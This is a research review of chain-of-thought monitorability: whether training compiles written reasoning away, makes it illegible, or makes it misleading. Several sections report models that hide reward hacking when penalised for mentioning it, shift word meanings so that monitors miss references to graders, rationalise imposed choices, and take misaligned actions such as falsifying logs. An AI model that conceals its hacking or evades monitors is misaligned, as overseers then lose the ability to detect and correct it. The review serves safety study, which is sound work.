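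Only the third version was significantly more accurate when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Its gain was 6.2 percentage points, which was not significantly larger than the first version's. Dalton also gave each version steps that the others had written. All three did best with steps from the third, so reinforcement learning had improved the written steps themselves. Blocking attention to statements about carrying changed later predictions more in the second and third versions than in the first. The carries were about equally easy to read from the internal activity of the first and third versions. There was no sign that training had moved the carrying from the written steps into the network.

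The results are the opposite of what compilation predicts, though they come from one model on one easy task. The accuracy comparison also leaves out responses that never finished, which were a problem for the third version on six-digit sums.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, also conclude that outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning steadily strengthens the link from steps to answer as training proceeds. Fine-tuning a model on another model's reasoning did not have this effect. They tested the link by replacing the written steps with random ones. On addition, DeepSeek-R1 then lost 72% of its accuracy, while GPT-4, which had no such training, lost less than 1%. On multiplication, however, R1 lost 34% and GPT-4 lost 95%. The two models are also very different, so their training may not explain the contrast.

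R1 writes out long reasoning and then a short solution, and the losses came from replacing the solution. Replacing the reasoning caused a loss of less than 2% on every task. This doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect on the answer, because R1 could still read the solution it had drawn from that reasoning.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) identifies this as a general problem with tests that alter a finished chain. A model reading a finished chain tends to copy the answer stated there and make little use of the steps, so corrupting them has little effect. The researchers instead interrupted a model while it was writing its own chain. After the first step, it could give fewer than 4% of the answers it would eventually get right. The steps therefore mattered while the model was writing them, which a test on the finished text would have missed. Yu and colleagues' measure of causal importance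 avoids the problem because it cuts the chain short.

### What a gradual schedule supplies

Researchers have also compiled written reasoning deliberately. In 2023, Deng and colleagues compared silent reasoning in a network to the way people go straight to a conclusion once they have thoroughly internalized a concept. Their first method trained one network to predict the internal states of another that wrote out its steps. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) describes a simpler method that worked better, which was to train a model to write the whole chain and then gradually remove the chain.

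Their example is 12 × 34, which is 48 + 360 = 408. They wrote each number backwards, so that the units came first. The training text after the equals sign then went through these stages:

- 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4
- 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4
- \+ 0 6 3 = 8 0 4
- and so on, until only 8 0 4 was left

If the chain has m tokens and the schedule has removed the first s of them, training minimizes

loss = −log p(remaining m − s tokens, answer | question)

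When s is 0, this is ordinary training on worked examples. When s reaches m, it is answer-only fine-tuning. The two ends of the schedule are familiar, but a model that starts at the second end does far worse than one that arrives there gradually:

| Task and model | Steps written out | Answers only | Steps removed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit × 4-digit, GPT-2 Small | 100% | 29% | 100% |
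| 5-digit × 5-digit, GPT-2 Small | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 9-digit × 9-digit, GPT-2 Small | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| Grade-school word problems, Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% |

GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers, learned to solve the nine-digit problems without writing out the steps, which had taken about 246 tokens, and it answered 11 times as fast. On the word problems, Mistral's accuracy fell by a quarter when it dropped the steps. On 11-digit multiplication, GPT-2 still needed some of the written steps, but with part of the chain removed, its accuracy stayed above 70% and it ran four times as fast.

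The method was also sensitive to the details of training. Removing 8 tokens per pass through the data worked on seven-digit multiplication, but removing 16 did not. Removing tokens from the end of the chain instead of the beginning worked much worse. Deng and his co-authors suspect this is because the last steps depend on all the earlier ones, and a network that no longer writes the last steps has only a few positions left in which to compute them. On nine-digit problems, removing 8 tokens per pass worked in one run and failed in another that differed only in its random starting point.

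The network that Bai and colleagues trained only on answers almost never got a whole four-digit multiplication right, but it got about 81% of the individual digits right. It quickly learned the first digit of the product and the last two, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four digits in the middle.

The units digit depends on a single product of two digits, but the fourth digit from the right depends on ten, because carries bring in all the columns to its right. To get that fourth digit right, a network needs something like the running total for its column. In 47 × 36, the total for the tens column was 49, which gives both the digit to write (9) and the number to carry (4). Training on answers penalizes a wrong digit but has no separate penalty for a wrong total, and the network settled into a state that small adjustments did not improve.

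The network trained on the gradual schedule did compute these totals. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the products required for the totals. Bai and colleagues confirmed the explanation by training a network on answers with an extra loss for predicting the running total at each digit. That network reached 99% accuracy without training on any written chains.

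So the schedule gives the network intermediate values as targets, which answers alone do not. It also makes each change small. When the first eight tokens of a chain are removed, the network only has to learn to do without those eight, because the rest are still in the training text. This resembles Anderson's composition, in which practice merges neighboring steps one pair at a time. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a theoretical version for a simpler task, deciding whether a selected set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The written steps form a tree of pairwise results, and the schedule removes them in growing batches that follow its levels.

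Models can sometimes learn multiplication from answers alone. Deng and his co-authors cite a 2-billion-parameter model that trained on many easy and hard arithmetic problems and reached 95% on four-digit problems without writing steps. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the digits in a single line. When the digit products were laid out in a grid, so that each step involved only neighboring cells, a network with 321 parameters was enough. Model size, training data and problem layout all affect whether training on answers alone works.

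Outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning falls between these cases. The model writes its own intermediate results, as in the first stage of the gradual schedule, but a reward for correctness doesn't push it to drop them. A length penalty would, and could act much like the schedule. The model could already solve Yu and colleagues' puzzles some of the time, which may be why training on answers was enough there. On a task like nine-digit multiplication, where a direct answer is almost never right, the reward would have almost nothing to reinforce.

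### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity, here to predict the model's final answer. If a probe can predict that answer before the model has written anything, the answer may not depend on the reasoning that follows.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried this on five models trained to follow instructions, including three from the Qwen2.5 family that Yu and colleagues started from. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. The results for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, show how the score varied with the task:

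| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behavior | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The more the written reasoning helped, the less well probes could predict the answer before the model wrote that reasoning. On logical deduction, the other four models' probes scored only 0.69 to 0.78.

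The early answers also had some influence. When Cox and colleagues pushed a model's activity toward the opposite answer, the model often switched its answer, and sometimes made up a fact to support the new one, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. On most tasks, replacing the whole chain with an ellipsis changed few answers. But even on anachronisms, where the models barely needed their reasoning, a misleading chain changed more than half of the answers.

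None of these models had gone through the kind of training that produced DeepSeek-R1, so such training can't be the only source of idle steps. Models that have gone through it show a similar split between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU, where many questions need only recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. At each point in a chain, they compared the output of a probe with the answer the model gave if forced to stop and with the judgment of a monitor that read only the text.

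On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the first step, long before the monitor could predict the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarize this as the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement, which is 0 when they improve together. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

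One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence from the start, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. Some of R1's deliberation did reflect uncertainty. It backtracked, reconsidered or reported a realization more than twice as often per step in chains where the probe was not confident throughout as in chains where it was. On a question about Python, the probe's prediction changed at about the point where R1 noted that the question concerned a newer version.

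Larger models in the R1 family tended to have readable answers earlier. That fits the idea that compilation begins with the easiest questions, but larger models also store more facts before any reinforcement learning, and MMLU mainly tests facts.

Probe results need careful interpretation, because a network's activity just before it writes a word has to contain information about that word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles in which a model names several candidates before choosing one. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 97% of the time, but a probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. Sixteen tokens before the model wrote its conclusion, probes still could not read the final answer. When a different model answered MMLU questions, however, the final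 answer was much easier to read than the candidate about to be named, so this caution applies less to the easy questions in Boppana and colleagues' study. Dalton's work on addition gives another reason for caution. Probes could read the carries, but swapping the activity that seemed to encode them produced the answer expected from a changed carry in at most 12.5% of cases.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5 models with versions fine-tuned on R1's chains to isolate the effect of reasoning training. It measures the share of steps at which the internal signal and the text agreed on whether the model had reached its answer. After fine-tuning, this share stayed at about 72% in the 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 50% to 56% in the 14-billion one and fell from 66% to 56% in the 32-billion one, with no consistent trend. These models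 were also trained to imitate R1's reasoning instead of being trained with rewards themselves. Agreement varied far more between tasks, from 91% on one logic test to 4% on a planning test, though these two figures come from different models.

Unlike Boppana and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that agreement tended to be lower where written reasoning improved accuracy most. Their measure may partly explain this, since it counts an answer as stated once its text appears anywhere in the chain, even in a list of options.

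Reasoning text can be idle on hard questions too. On difficult benchmarks, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that between 32% and 67% of reasoning tokens came after the model's answer had changed for the last time. In *Concise-9B* (2026), the answer typically became fixed 36% of the way through the chain. Training the model to be concise moved this point to 56%, because the model stopped sooner after reaching its answer. But the last change can be identified only in hindsight. Someone who checks a sum and finds no mistake keeps the same answer, and she could not have known in advance that the check was unnecessary.

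Overseers often care more about what a model does than about its answers to test questions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a reasoning model would call a tool, such as a search engine. A simple probe could predict this with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the model's internal activity toward the other choice changed its behavior in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The model then often gave reasons for the imposed choice in its chain of thought.

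## Which training pressures make written reasoning hard to read or misleading

Even a chain of thought that a model depends on may be unreadable or leave out a plan to cheat. Rewarding correct answers might be enough to cause either problem, but other pressures developers add, such as penalties for long chains or for what a model admits, might also cause them.

### Gibberish that came partly from a faulty host

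*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave a coherent final response. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more legible reasoning. Among models trained the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible reasoning, and legibility got worse as questions got harder. When Jose cut chains off where they became too hard to read, accuracy fell by 53%.

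This looked like strong evidence that outcome-only training makes reasoning unreadable, but part of it came from a technical fault. Researchers often run R1 through hosting companies, whose setups differ. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist repeated Jose's R1 experiment with the same code and a different host. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded how hard the reasoning was to read:

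| | Jose's host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. No chain from the second host scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported that 29% of R1's chains scored above 7. On the questions where Jose's chains were least legible, R1 was wrong 78% of the time on his host and 48% of the time on the second. Jose agreed that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He also said the grader had sometimes given bad scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

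Hosting can't explain everything, because DeepSeek-AI itself reported that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read. Jose also thinks the QwQ results may depend less on the host, though he isn't confident. The 53% drop is harder to interpret because cutting a chain short removes forward passes, along with any readable steps that came later, so accuracy could fall even if the gibberish did nothing. In another test, Jose generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness.

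Claude's readable reasoning doesn't show that training on outcomes alone leaves reasoning readable. According to the discussion under the forum essay *The unintelligibility is ours*, Anthropic trained the reasoning of its earlier models directly, and its later models learned from those models' chains of thought before their own reinforcement learning.

### How far a reward for answers lets language drift

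Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, asked how far an outcome reward would let a model's language move away from human language. They define the drift of a model π as the average, over questions, of

Σ P(chain, answer | question) × log [P(chain, answer | question) / π(chain, answer | question)]

where P describes what people would write and the sum runs over every possible chain and answer. Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it is large if the model hardly ever writes what people often would.

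Sullivan and Koller proved that fine-tuning on worked examples keeps drift below a fixed limit, because the examples specify the reasoning as well as the answer. An outcome reward sets no such limit, so a model could replace every word of its reasoning with another and earn the same reward, as long as it still reached the right answers.

They also proved that loosening any cap on drift allows a higher reward. They take this to suggest that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up some performance. But their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the chain, so drift can increase even if the reasoning stays in flawless English. Suppose people get 47 × 36 right 95% of the time. A model that is also right 95% of the time has no drift in its answers. If the model is right 99.99% of the time, its answers alone add about 0.26 to the drift. This amount grows without limit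 as the model approaches perfect accuracy, because it stops making the mistakes people make.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the extra drift can come entirely from the answers. They argue that if a model wrote the reasoning that leads people to a wrong answer and then gave the right one, its words would no longer mean what they appear to mean. That is fair, but a model could also write better reasoning in ordinary English, and the theorem doesn't show that this would lower its reward.

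In these experiments, reinforcement learning caused more drift than fine-tuning did when a task required reasoning that the starting model could not already produce. Models trained separately from the same starting model on the same data also developed different quirks, so a monitor trained on the same tasks might be unable to read another model's chain of thought.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows how an outcome reward can encourage a model to mix languages in its reasoning. As reinforcement learning improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers, its rate of language mixing on English mathematics problems rose from 25% to 100%. Among responses to the same question, those that mixed languages scored higher on average than those in a single language, so training made mixing more common. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that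 models mixed languages more on harder tasks but usually gave the final answer in the language of the question.

Bilingual people switch languages too, as Sullivan and Koller note, and a monitor that knows both languages can still follow the reasoning. Changes in the meaning of familiar words are harder to detect. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the company's o3 model during reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, before any safety training. Early on, o3 rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used these words more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be checking or grading its work. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot this change, and a monitor looking for words like "test" or "grader" could easily miss it.

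Such drift isn't inevitable. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model wrote well-structured, readable derivations without any supervision of their format. Like R1-Zero, the model went through reinforcement learning without first imitating examples of reasoning. The evidence for readability is a showcase of the model's reasoning, which is weaker evidence than a random sample would be.

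### Shorthand, residue or damage

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex provides some evidence that strange passages in a model's reasoning can be useful shorthand. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, 0.55% of this model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, according to a comment under *The unintelligibility is ours*. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences. But they were also more frequent when the reasoning fell into repetitive loops, which looks more like a malfunction than an efficient code. If a strange passage is useful shorthand, removing it should make the model's answers worse.

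A strange word can also be a harmless by-product of training, since training reinforces every token in a successful response equally. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct and a meaningless word appears in 4 of the 16. By chance alone, at least 3 of those 4 will be correct about 28% of the time, and training will then make the word more common. It is equally likely that at least 3 will be wrong, which would make the word less common. Over many rounds the word's frequency can drift far from where it started, and the reward does not correct the drift.

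Other oddities may come from safety training. The released o3 sometimes wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". Schoen, who worked on the o3 study, argued in the same discussion that these repetitions came largely from safety training, which included fine-tuning on chains of thought. Before that stage, he said, o3 already used words with changed meanings but did not show the extreme repetition. If he is right, the changed meanings came from the earlier training for ability.

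Nostalgebraist replied that even the earlier o3 chains were much stranger than those of any other developer's models, including more capable ones. This could mean that something unusual happened at OpenAI. Schoen answered that other developers may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable. Outsiders can't check this, so comparing released models can't show whether rewarding answers usually leads to this much drift.

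### Vygotsky on children's private speech

One commenter compared o3's reasoning before safety training to notes on a phone that only their author can read. In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), the psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a similar change in young children, who often talk to themselves while they play or draw. He thought that children used this talk to guide themselves, and that it became silent *inner speech* around school age. Jean Piaget had thought that it faded as children learned to take account of their listeners. When Vygotsky made a task harder, for example by leaving out a pencil that a child needed, children talked to themselves nearly twice as much.

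Before this speech goes silent, it gets shorter because the child leaves out what she already knows, especially the subject of the sentence. Adults do this too when they share enough context, as when people waiting for a tram say only "coming". Words in inner speech also pick up private meanings from the situations in which the child has used them. A three-year-old's talk to herself is about as easy to follow as her talk to others, but an outsider can understand little of what a seven-year-old says to herself.

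In Anderson's theory, a learner drops a step because she no longer needs it. In Vygotsky's account, a child still needs the words but has no listener who needs them spelled out, which is closer to what happened to o3's vocabulary. An outcome reward likewise gives a model no reason to make its chain of thought clear to anyone else, although the model must still write a final answer that the checker can read.

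The comparison with children's private speech is weaker on hard problems. The children Vygotsky studied spoke aloud more when they ran into difficulty, which made their thinking easier to observe. Jose found that models' reasoning became less legible on harder questions. Faulty hosting may account for some of this, but the study of language mixing found a similar pattern. Reinforcement learning also made R1-Zero's chains of thought longer, whereas children's private speech shrinks.

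### How a length penalty can force ambiguity

Developers often add rewards that apply to the reasoning itself. In work published on Google DeepMind's safety research blog, Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah (2026) proposed a way to predict which of these rewards will harm monitoring. They split the total into two parts:

reward = reward for the output + reward for the text of the chain

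The reward for the output pushes the model to do whatever computation produces a good result. The reward for the text affects only what the model writes. What matters is whether a text can score well and still describe that computation accurately:

| Reward on the text | Example | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict with the output reward | A penalty for mentioning a form of cheating that still pays | Worse |
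| Orthogonal to it | A reward for writing only in capital letters | None |
| Aligned with it | A reward for logically sound steps | Better |

A model required to write its reasoning in capitals can still write that it is going to cheat, but if it loses reward for mentioning the cheating, it can't describe it and still earn full reward for both the task and the reasoning.

Kaufmann and his colleagues tested this on a task in which a model tracks a coin through a series of flips. In their experiment, a tight length penalty led to abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what the model was reasoning about. Suppose the coin starts heads up and the instructions are "turn, turn, leave". The model could write that the coin shows tails, then heads, then heads again, but under the penalty it might write only "T H H". A reader can't tell whether "T" stands for "tails" or for the instruction "turn",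 and with less context might not realize that the reasoning is about a coin.

This pressure can be strong under the length penalty described earlier, which gives a correct response a reward of 1 − γ × length. Suppose there are 30 instructions and γ is 0.001. Writing each result in five tokens takes 150 tokens and gets a reward of 0.85 for a correct answer. Writing each in one token takes 30 tokens and gets 0.97. If the longer version is always right, the shorter one still gets a higher average reward as long as it is right at least 88% of the time. Training would favor the abbreviations even if they caused occasional mistakes.

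A milder length penalty need not make reasoning harder to read. A model that checks the same sum three times can drop two of the checks and still describe the calculation in plain words. The penalty starts to conflict with readability when it is so strong that even the shortest clear description loses too much reward.

The researchers also tested a model that inserted a *backdoor*, a hidden weakness, into computer code. In both settings, monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to train on, which the researchers attribute to current models' strong tendency to reason openly. That resistance may weaken as models get better at controlling their chains of thought on request. According to Pachocki and colleagues, reinforcement learning can increase this ability.

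Their framework assumes that the chain starts out readable and that the model does its important reasoning in it, so it doesn't cover idle steps. It also doesn't explain the slow drift that Sullivan and Koller studied, which occurred with no reward applied to the text.

### Penalties for admitting a hack

*Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Developers might want to penalize a model whenever its chain of thought mentions reward hacking. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that a model can respond by hiding its intentions while it continues to hack.

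Google found signs of this when it analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate how training affects chains of thought. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

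If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. A monitor reading the chain of thought could still have seen most hacks, but anyone who judged the model by how often it used hacking-related words would have thought its behavior was improving.

Google also looked at a comparable run with the thoughts hidden during training. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the pressure on the thoughts, rather than the rest of the training, caused the silence. But this was a single small comparison, and a longer run might have ended differently.

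### Penalties on the output can reach the reasoning

An obvious precaution is to judge only the model's output and leave its chain of thought alone. Baker and colleagues' work at OpenAI led to that recommendation. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, showed that it can fail, because a penalty on the output can also change the reasoning. They call this *feedback spillover*. The update rule for outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning helps to explain why it happens. Written as two parts, the update moves the weights in the direction

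(reward − baseline) × [∇ log p(chain | question) + ∇ log p(output | question, chain)]

A penalty on the output lowers the reward, which scales the training updates for both the chain of thought and the output. Suppose a model's output mentions a forbidden topic 80% of the time when its chain of thought does, and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If the model loses one point for each output that mentions the topic, chains that avoid it score 0.6 points higher on average. Training makes those chains more common even though the chains themselves aren't scored. Drori and colleagues call this *conditional* spillover.

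The other mechanism, *parametric* spillover, arises because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output. When training adjusts the weights to make the output look safe, it can make the reasoning look safe too.

In one experiment, researchers chose the correct answers to questions at random, so a model could do well only by using a hint that gave the answer away. When they penalized the model for mentioning the hint in its output, it kept using the hint but mentioned it much less often in its reasoning. In another experiment, the model could reliably pass a task only by reading the solution from the program that checked its answer. After the researchers penalized it for mentioning this in its output, it still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning referred less often to where the answer came from.

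In a third experiment, researchers penalized a model for writing a particular intermediate expression in algebra, and the expression also disappeared from its chain of thought. They later clarified that the model may have switched to a method that didn't require the expression, so they did not consider this concealment.

They also tried to block each mechanism. To prevent parametric spillover, they used separate models for the chain and the output. To prevent conditional spillover, they removed the part of the update that rewards a chain for leading to a safe-looking output. Together, these changes eliminated spillover in the experiment with the checking program, with little loss of reward. In the experiment with hints, the same changes preserved the chain's mentions of the hint but reduced the reward almost to zero.

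Spillover makes it hard to say that any commercial model's reasoning is free of pressure. R1's helpfulness model scored only the final summary, but it could still have affected the chain through both mechanisms. Spillover becomes a problem for monitors when the developer penalizes the output for revealing something the model is still rewarded for doing.

### Telling practice from learning what not to say

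Practice affects steps according to how familiar they are, regardless of their content. The experienced golfers forgot the details of an ordinary putt but remembered them when they used an unfamiliar putter. If training acts on a model in the same way, its reasoning should shrink first on easy, repeated problems, and it should lose harmless steps as readily as incriminating ones. A length penalty comes closest to producing this pattern. It discourages extra steps, as the penalty on time does in ACT-R, and the model, like Vygotsky's children, leaves out whatever it can manage without.

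The drift that can occur under outcome rewards fits the comparison with expert practice less well. It is more like the phone notes that only their author can read. Practice has its largest effects on routine work, but Sullivan and Koller found the drift on new kinds of task, and language mixing grew with difficulty.

Penalties for revealing something, by contrast, make the model stop mentioning one subject, though it may write as fully as before about everything else. In Google's run, the behavior became more common even as the model mentioned it less. Similarly, a person who learns that her emails may be used against her stops putting certain things in writing but remains just as aware of them. The surgeons who left out steps while teaching had no such reason to hide what they knew.

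Readers may struggle to tell from the text alone whether a model has changed its behavior or only its account of it. One of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's scenarios put o3 under pressure to falsify a log. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, the share of responses in which it reasoned about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have continued to consider who was checking its work but stopped writing this down. The researchers were still looking for a way to distinguish the two.

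## How much silent reasoning comes from pretraining, architecture and reinforcement learning

A model may also write out less of its reasoning because it can now solve more problems silently. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems able to answer much harder questions without written reasoning than the company's earlier models could. The models also differ in pretraining, reinforcement learning and, reportedly, architecture. Any of these differences could be responsible, so a drop in written reasoning isn't enough to show that outcome-only training compiles it away.

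### Measuring silent ability in minutes

To measure no-CoT capability, researchers switch off a model's reasoning mode, or tell the model to answer immediately, and count its correct answers. The percentage depends on how hard the questions are, so researchers often convert it to a *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Researchers time people on the tasks, or estimate the times, and fit a curve to the model's results. A simple one is

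p(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the person's time, h is the horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 minutes and b is 1, the model solves 80% of one-minute tasks, 50% of four-minute tasks and 20% of sixteen-minute tasks.

A model with a long horizon may silently go through fewer steps than a person doing the same task. Someone might spend twenty minutes looking for a theorem that settles a problem in one line, while a model that already knows the theorem needs only that line.

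The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated Astra's no-CoT horizon in mathematics at about 30 minutes. The essay puts the horizon expected from Astra's general ability at five to nine minutes.

The institute warned that *contamination*, the presence of test problems in Astra's training data, may have inflated the estimate. A model that has seen a problem with its answer can recall the answer, as Logan's participants did, and this recall is then mistaken for half an hour of silent reasoning. The institute also had limited time for the test, and outsiders can't repeat it because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a mode in which Astra answers without reasoning.

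Some models also write out reasoning when told not to, which makes their silent ability look better than it is. One fix is to mark every such answer wrong and drop any model that reasons in writing on more than 10% of the questions. The remaining scores may then be up to 10 percentage points too low, but written reasoning can't inflate them.

The answer format can affect a model's score even when the model writes no reasoning. A model that has always written out its reasoning first may do badly when it has to answer immediately, as may have happened with the loan-approval model. If later training gets it more used to answering directly, its score will rise even if it can't do any more computation in a forward pass.

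### What OpenAI found in November 2026

Pachocki and his colleagues at OpenAI studied four possible influences on monitorability: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and *model-generated data*, which is training text written by other models. They used two proxies for monitorability. The first was no-CoT capability, which is how well a model solves tasks without writing a chain of thought. It matters because a model can't reveal in its chain of thought what it never needed to write there. The second was CoT controllability, which is how well a model can shape its chain of thought as instructed while still solving the task. It matters because a model that can do this might also be able to leave out incriminating thoughts.

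Researchers found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without written steps, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. They call their measurements of unwritten reasoning and controllability imperfect proxies, but predict from the two together that monitorability will decline. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a similar decline in the institute's own tests.

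In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result is a *base model*, which developers then train further. They measure how well it predicts by its *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(next token))

Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to 12.5% lowers the perplexity to 8.

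Lower perplexity plausibly brings more silent skill because people leave most of their thinking out of what they write. A chess report gives the move that a player spent ten minutes choosing, and a textbook prints the answers at the back. To predict such text better, a model has to memorize the answers or get better at working them out without seeing the steps. If a web page contains "47 × 36 = 1692" with no working, the model's loss on the answer is the same as in answer-only fine-tuning. Pretraining therefore includes a vast amount of training on answers alone, before any reinforcement learning.

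These findings make reinforcement learning less likely to be the main source of silent reasoning skill, although they don't rule it out. Pachocki and his colleagues credit reinforcement learning with greater controllability, but that isn't evidence that it adds nothing to no-CoT capability. In Yu and colleagues' puzzles, a small model rewarded only for correct answers learned to answer without writing out its reasoning, so outcome rewards can build silent skill when the model has to answer directly. It is less clear how much they build when the model is free to write out its reasoning.

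### The link between perplexity and silent work

In the pseudonymous forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. The writer argues that every leading developer should publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

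Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports its estimate that an internal OpenAI model can silently do tasks that take a person 25 minutes, with an error range of 15 to 50 minutes. If the trend continues, models will silently do hour-long tasks by 2027. An hour is 1.2 times the top of the range but four times the bottom, so it is very uncertain how close the model is to doing hour-long tasks.

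The post's claim of exponential growth is based on a straight-line plot of silent ability against perplexity. This makes sense if the plot shows time horizons on a logarithmic scale. Each equal improvement in perplexity would then multiply the horizon by the same factor, say from 5 minutes to 10 and then to 20.

The post also checks the relationship on 25 open-weight models, estimating their perplexity on one alignment team's internal code, documents and Slack messages. Private text is a sensible choice because the models probably didn't train on it, so they can't predict it well just by remembering it.

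But a correlation between perplexity and silent ability doesn't show how much of that ability came from pretraining. draganover compares the perplexity of base models with the no-CoT capability of the finished models, which had been trained further. A company that spends more on pretraining probably spends more on reinforcement learning too, so lower perplexity could go with greater silent ability even if reinforcement learning produced some of that ability.

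GPT-6.2 Astra makes the relationship harder to interpret. It appears to be on trend in OpenAI's plot, but OpenAI included it when fitting the line, and an unusual model pulls a fitted line toward itself. In the post's version, which fits the line only to earlier models, Astra is about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, according to Barlark, and about 8 above on another.

Those distances measure Astra against the scatter of earlier models around the line. They don't account for the possibility that the line bends beyond the range of those models, or that Astra had seen some of the test questions. If the excess is real, perplexity can't explain all of Astra's silent ability. The post attributes further gains to architectural changes such as the one reported in Astra. It also concludes that no-CoT capability would keep growing even if perplexity improvements paused, which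 implies that pretraining isn't the only source.

### Why controllability first fell and then rose

In March 2026, OpenAI published more reassuring results. Its researchers and outside collaborators built more than 13,000 tasks by taking problems from existing tests of science, coding and other skills and adding an instruction about the chain of thought. A model might have to reason entirely in lowercase, add a given word to every sentence, or solve a genetics problem without writing "chromosome". The controllability score was the share of chains that followed the instruction.

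OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that all 13 reasoning models scored poorly at following instructions about their chains of thought, from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. They were much better at controlling what they wrote for the user. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, by Lee, He and colleagues, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in 61.9% of its final outputs but only 2.7% of its chains of thought.

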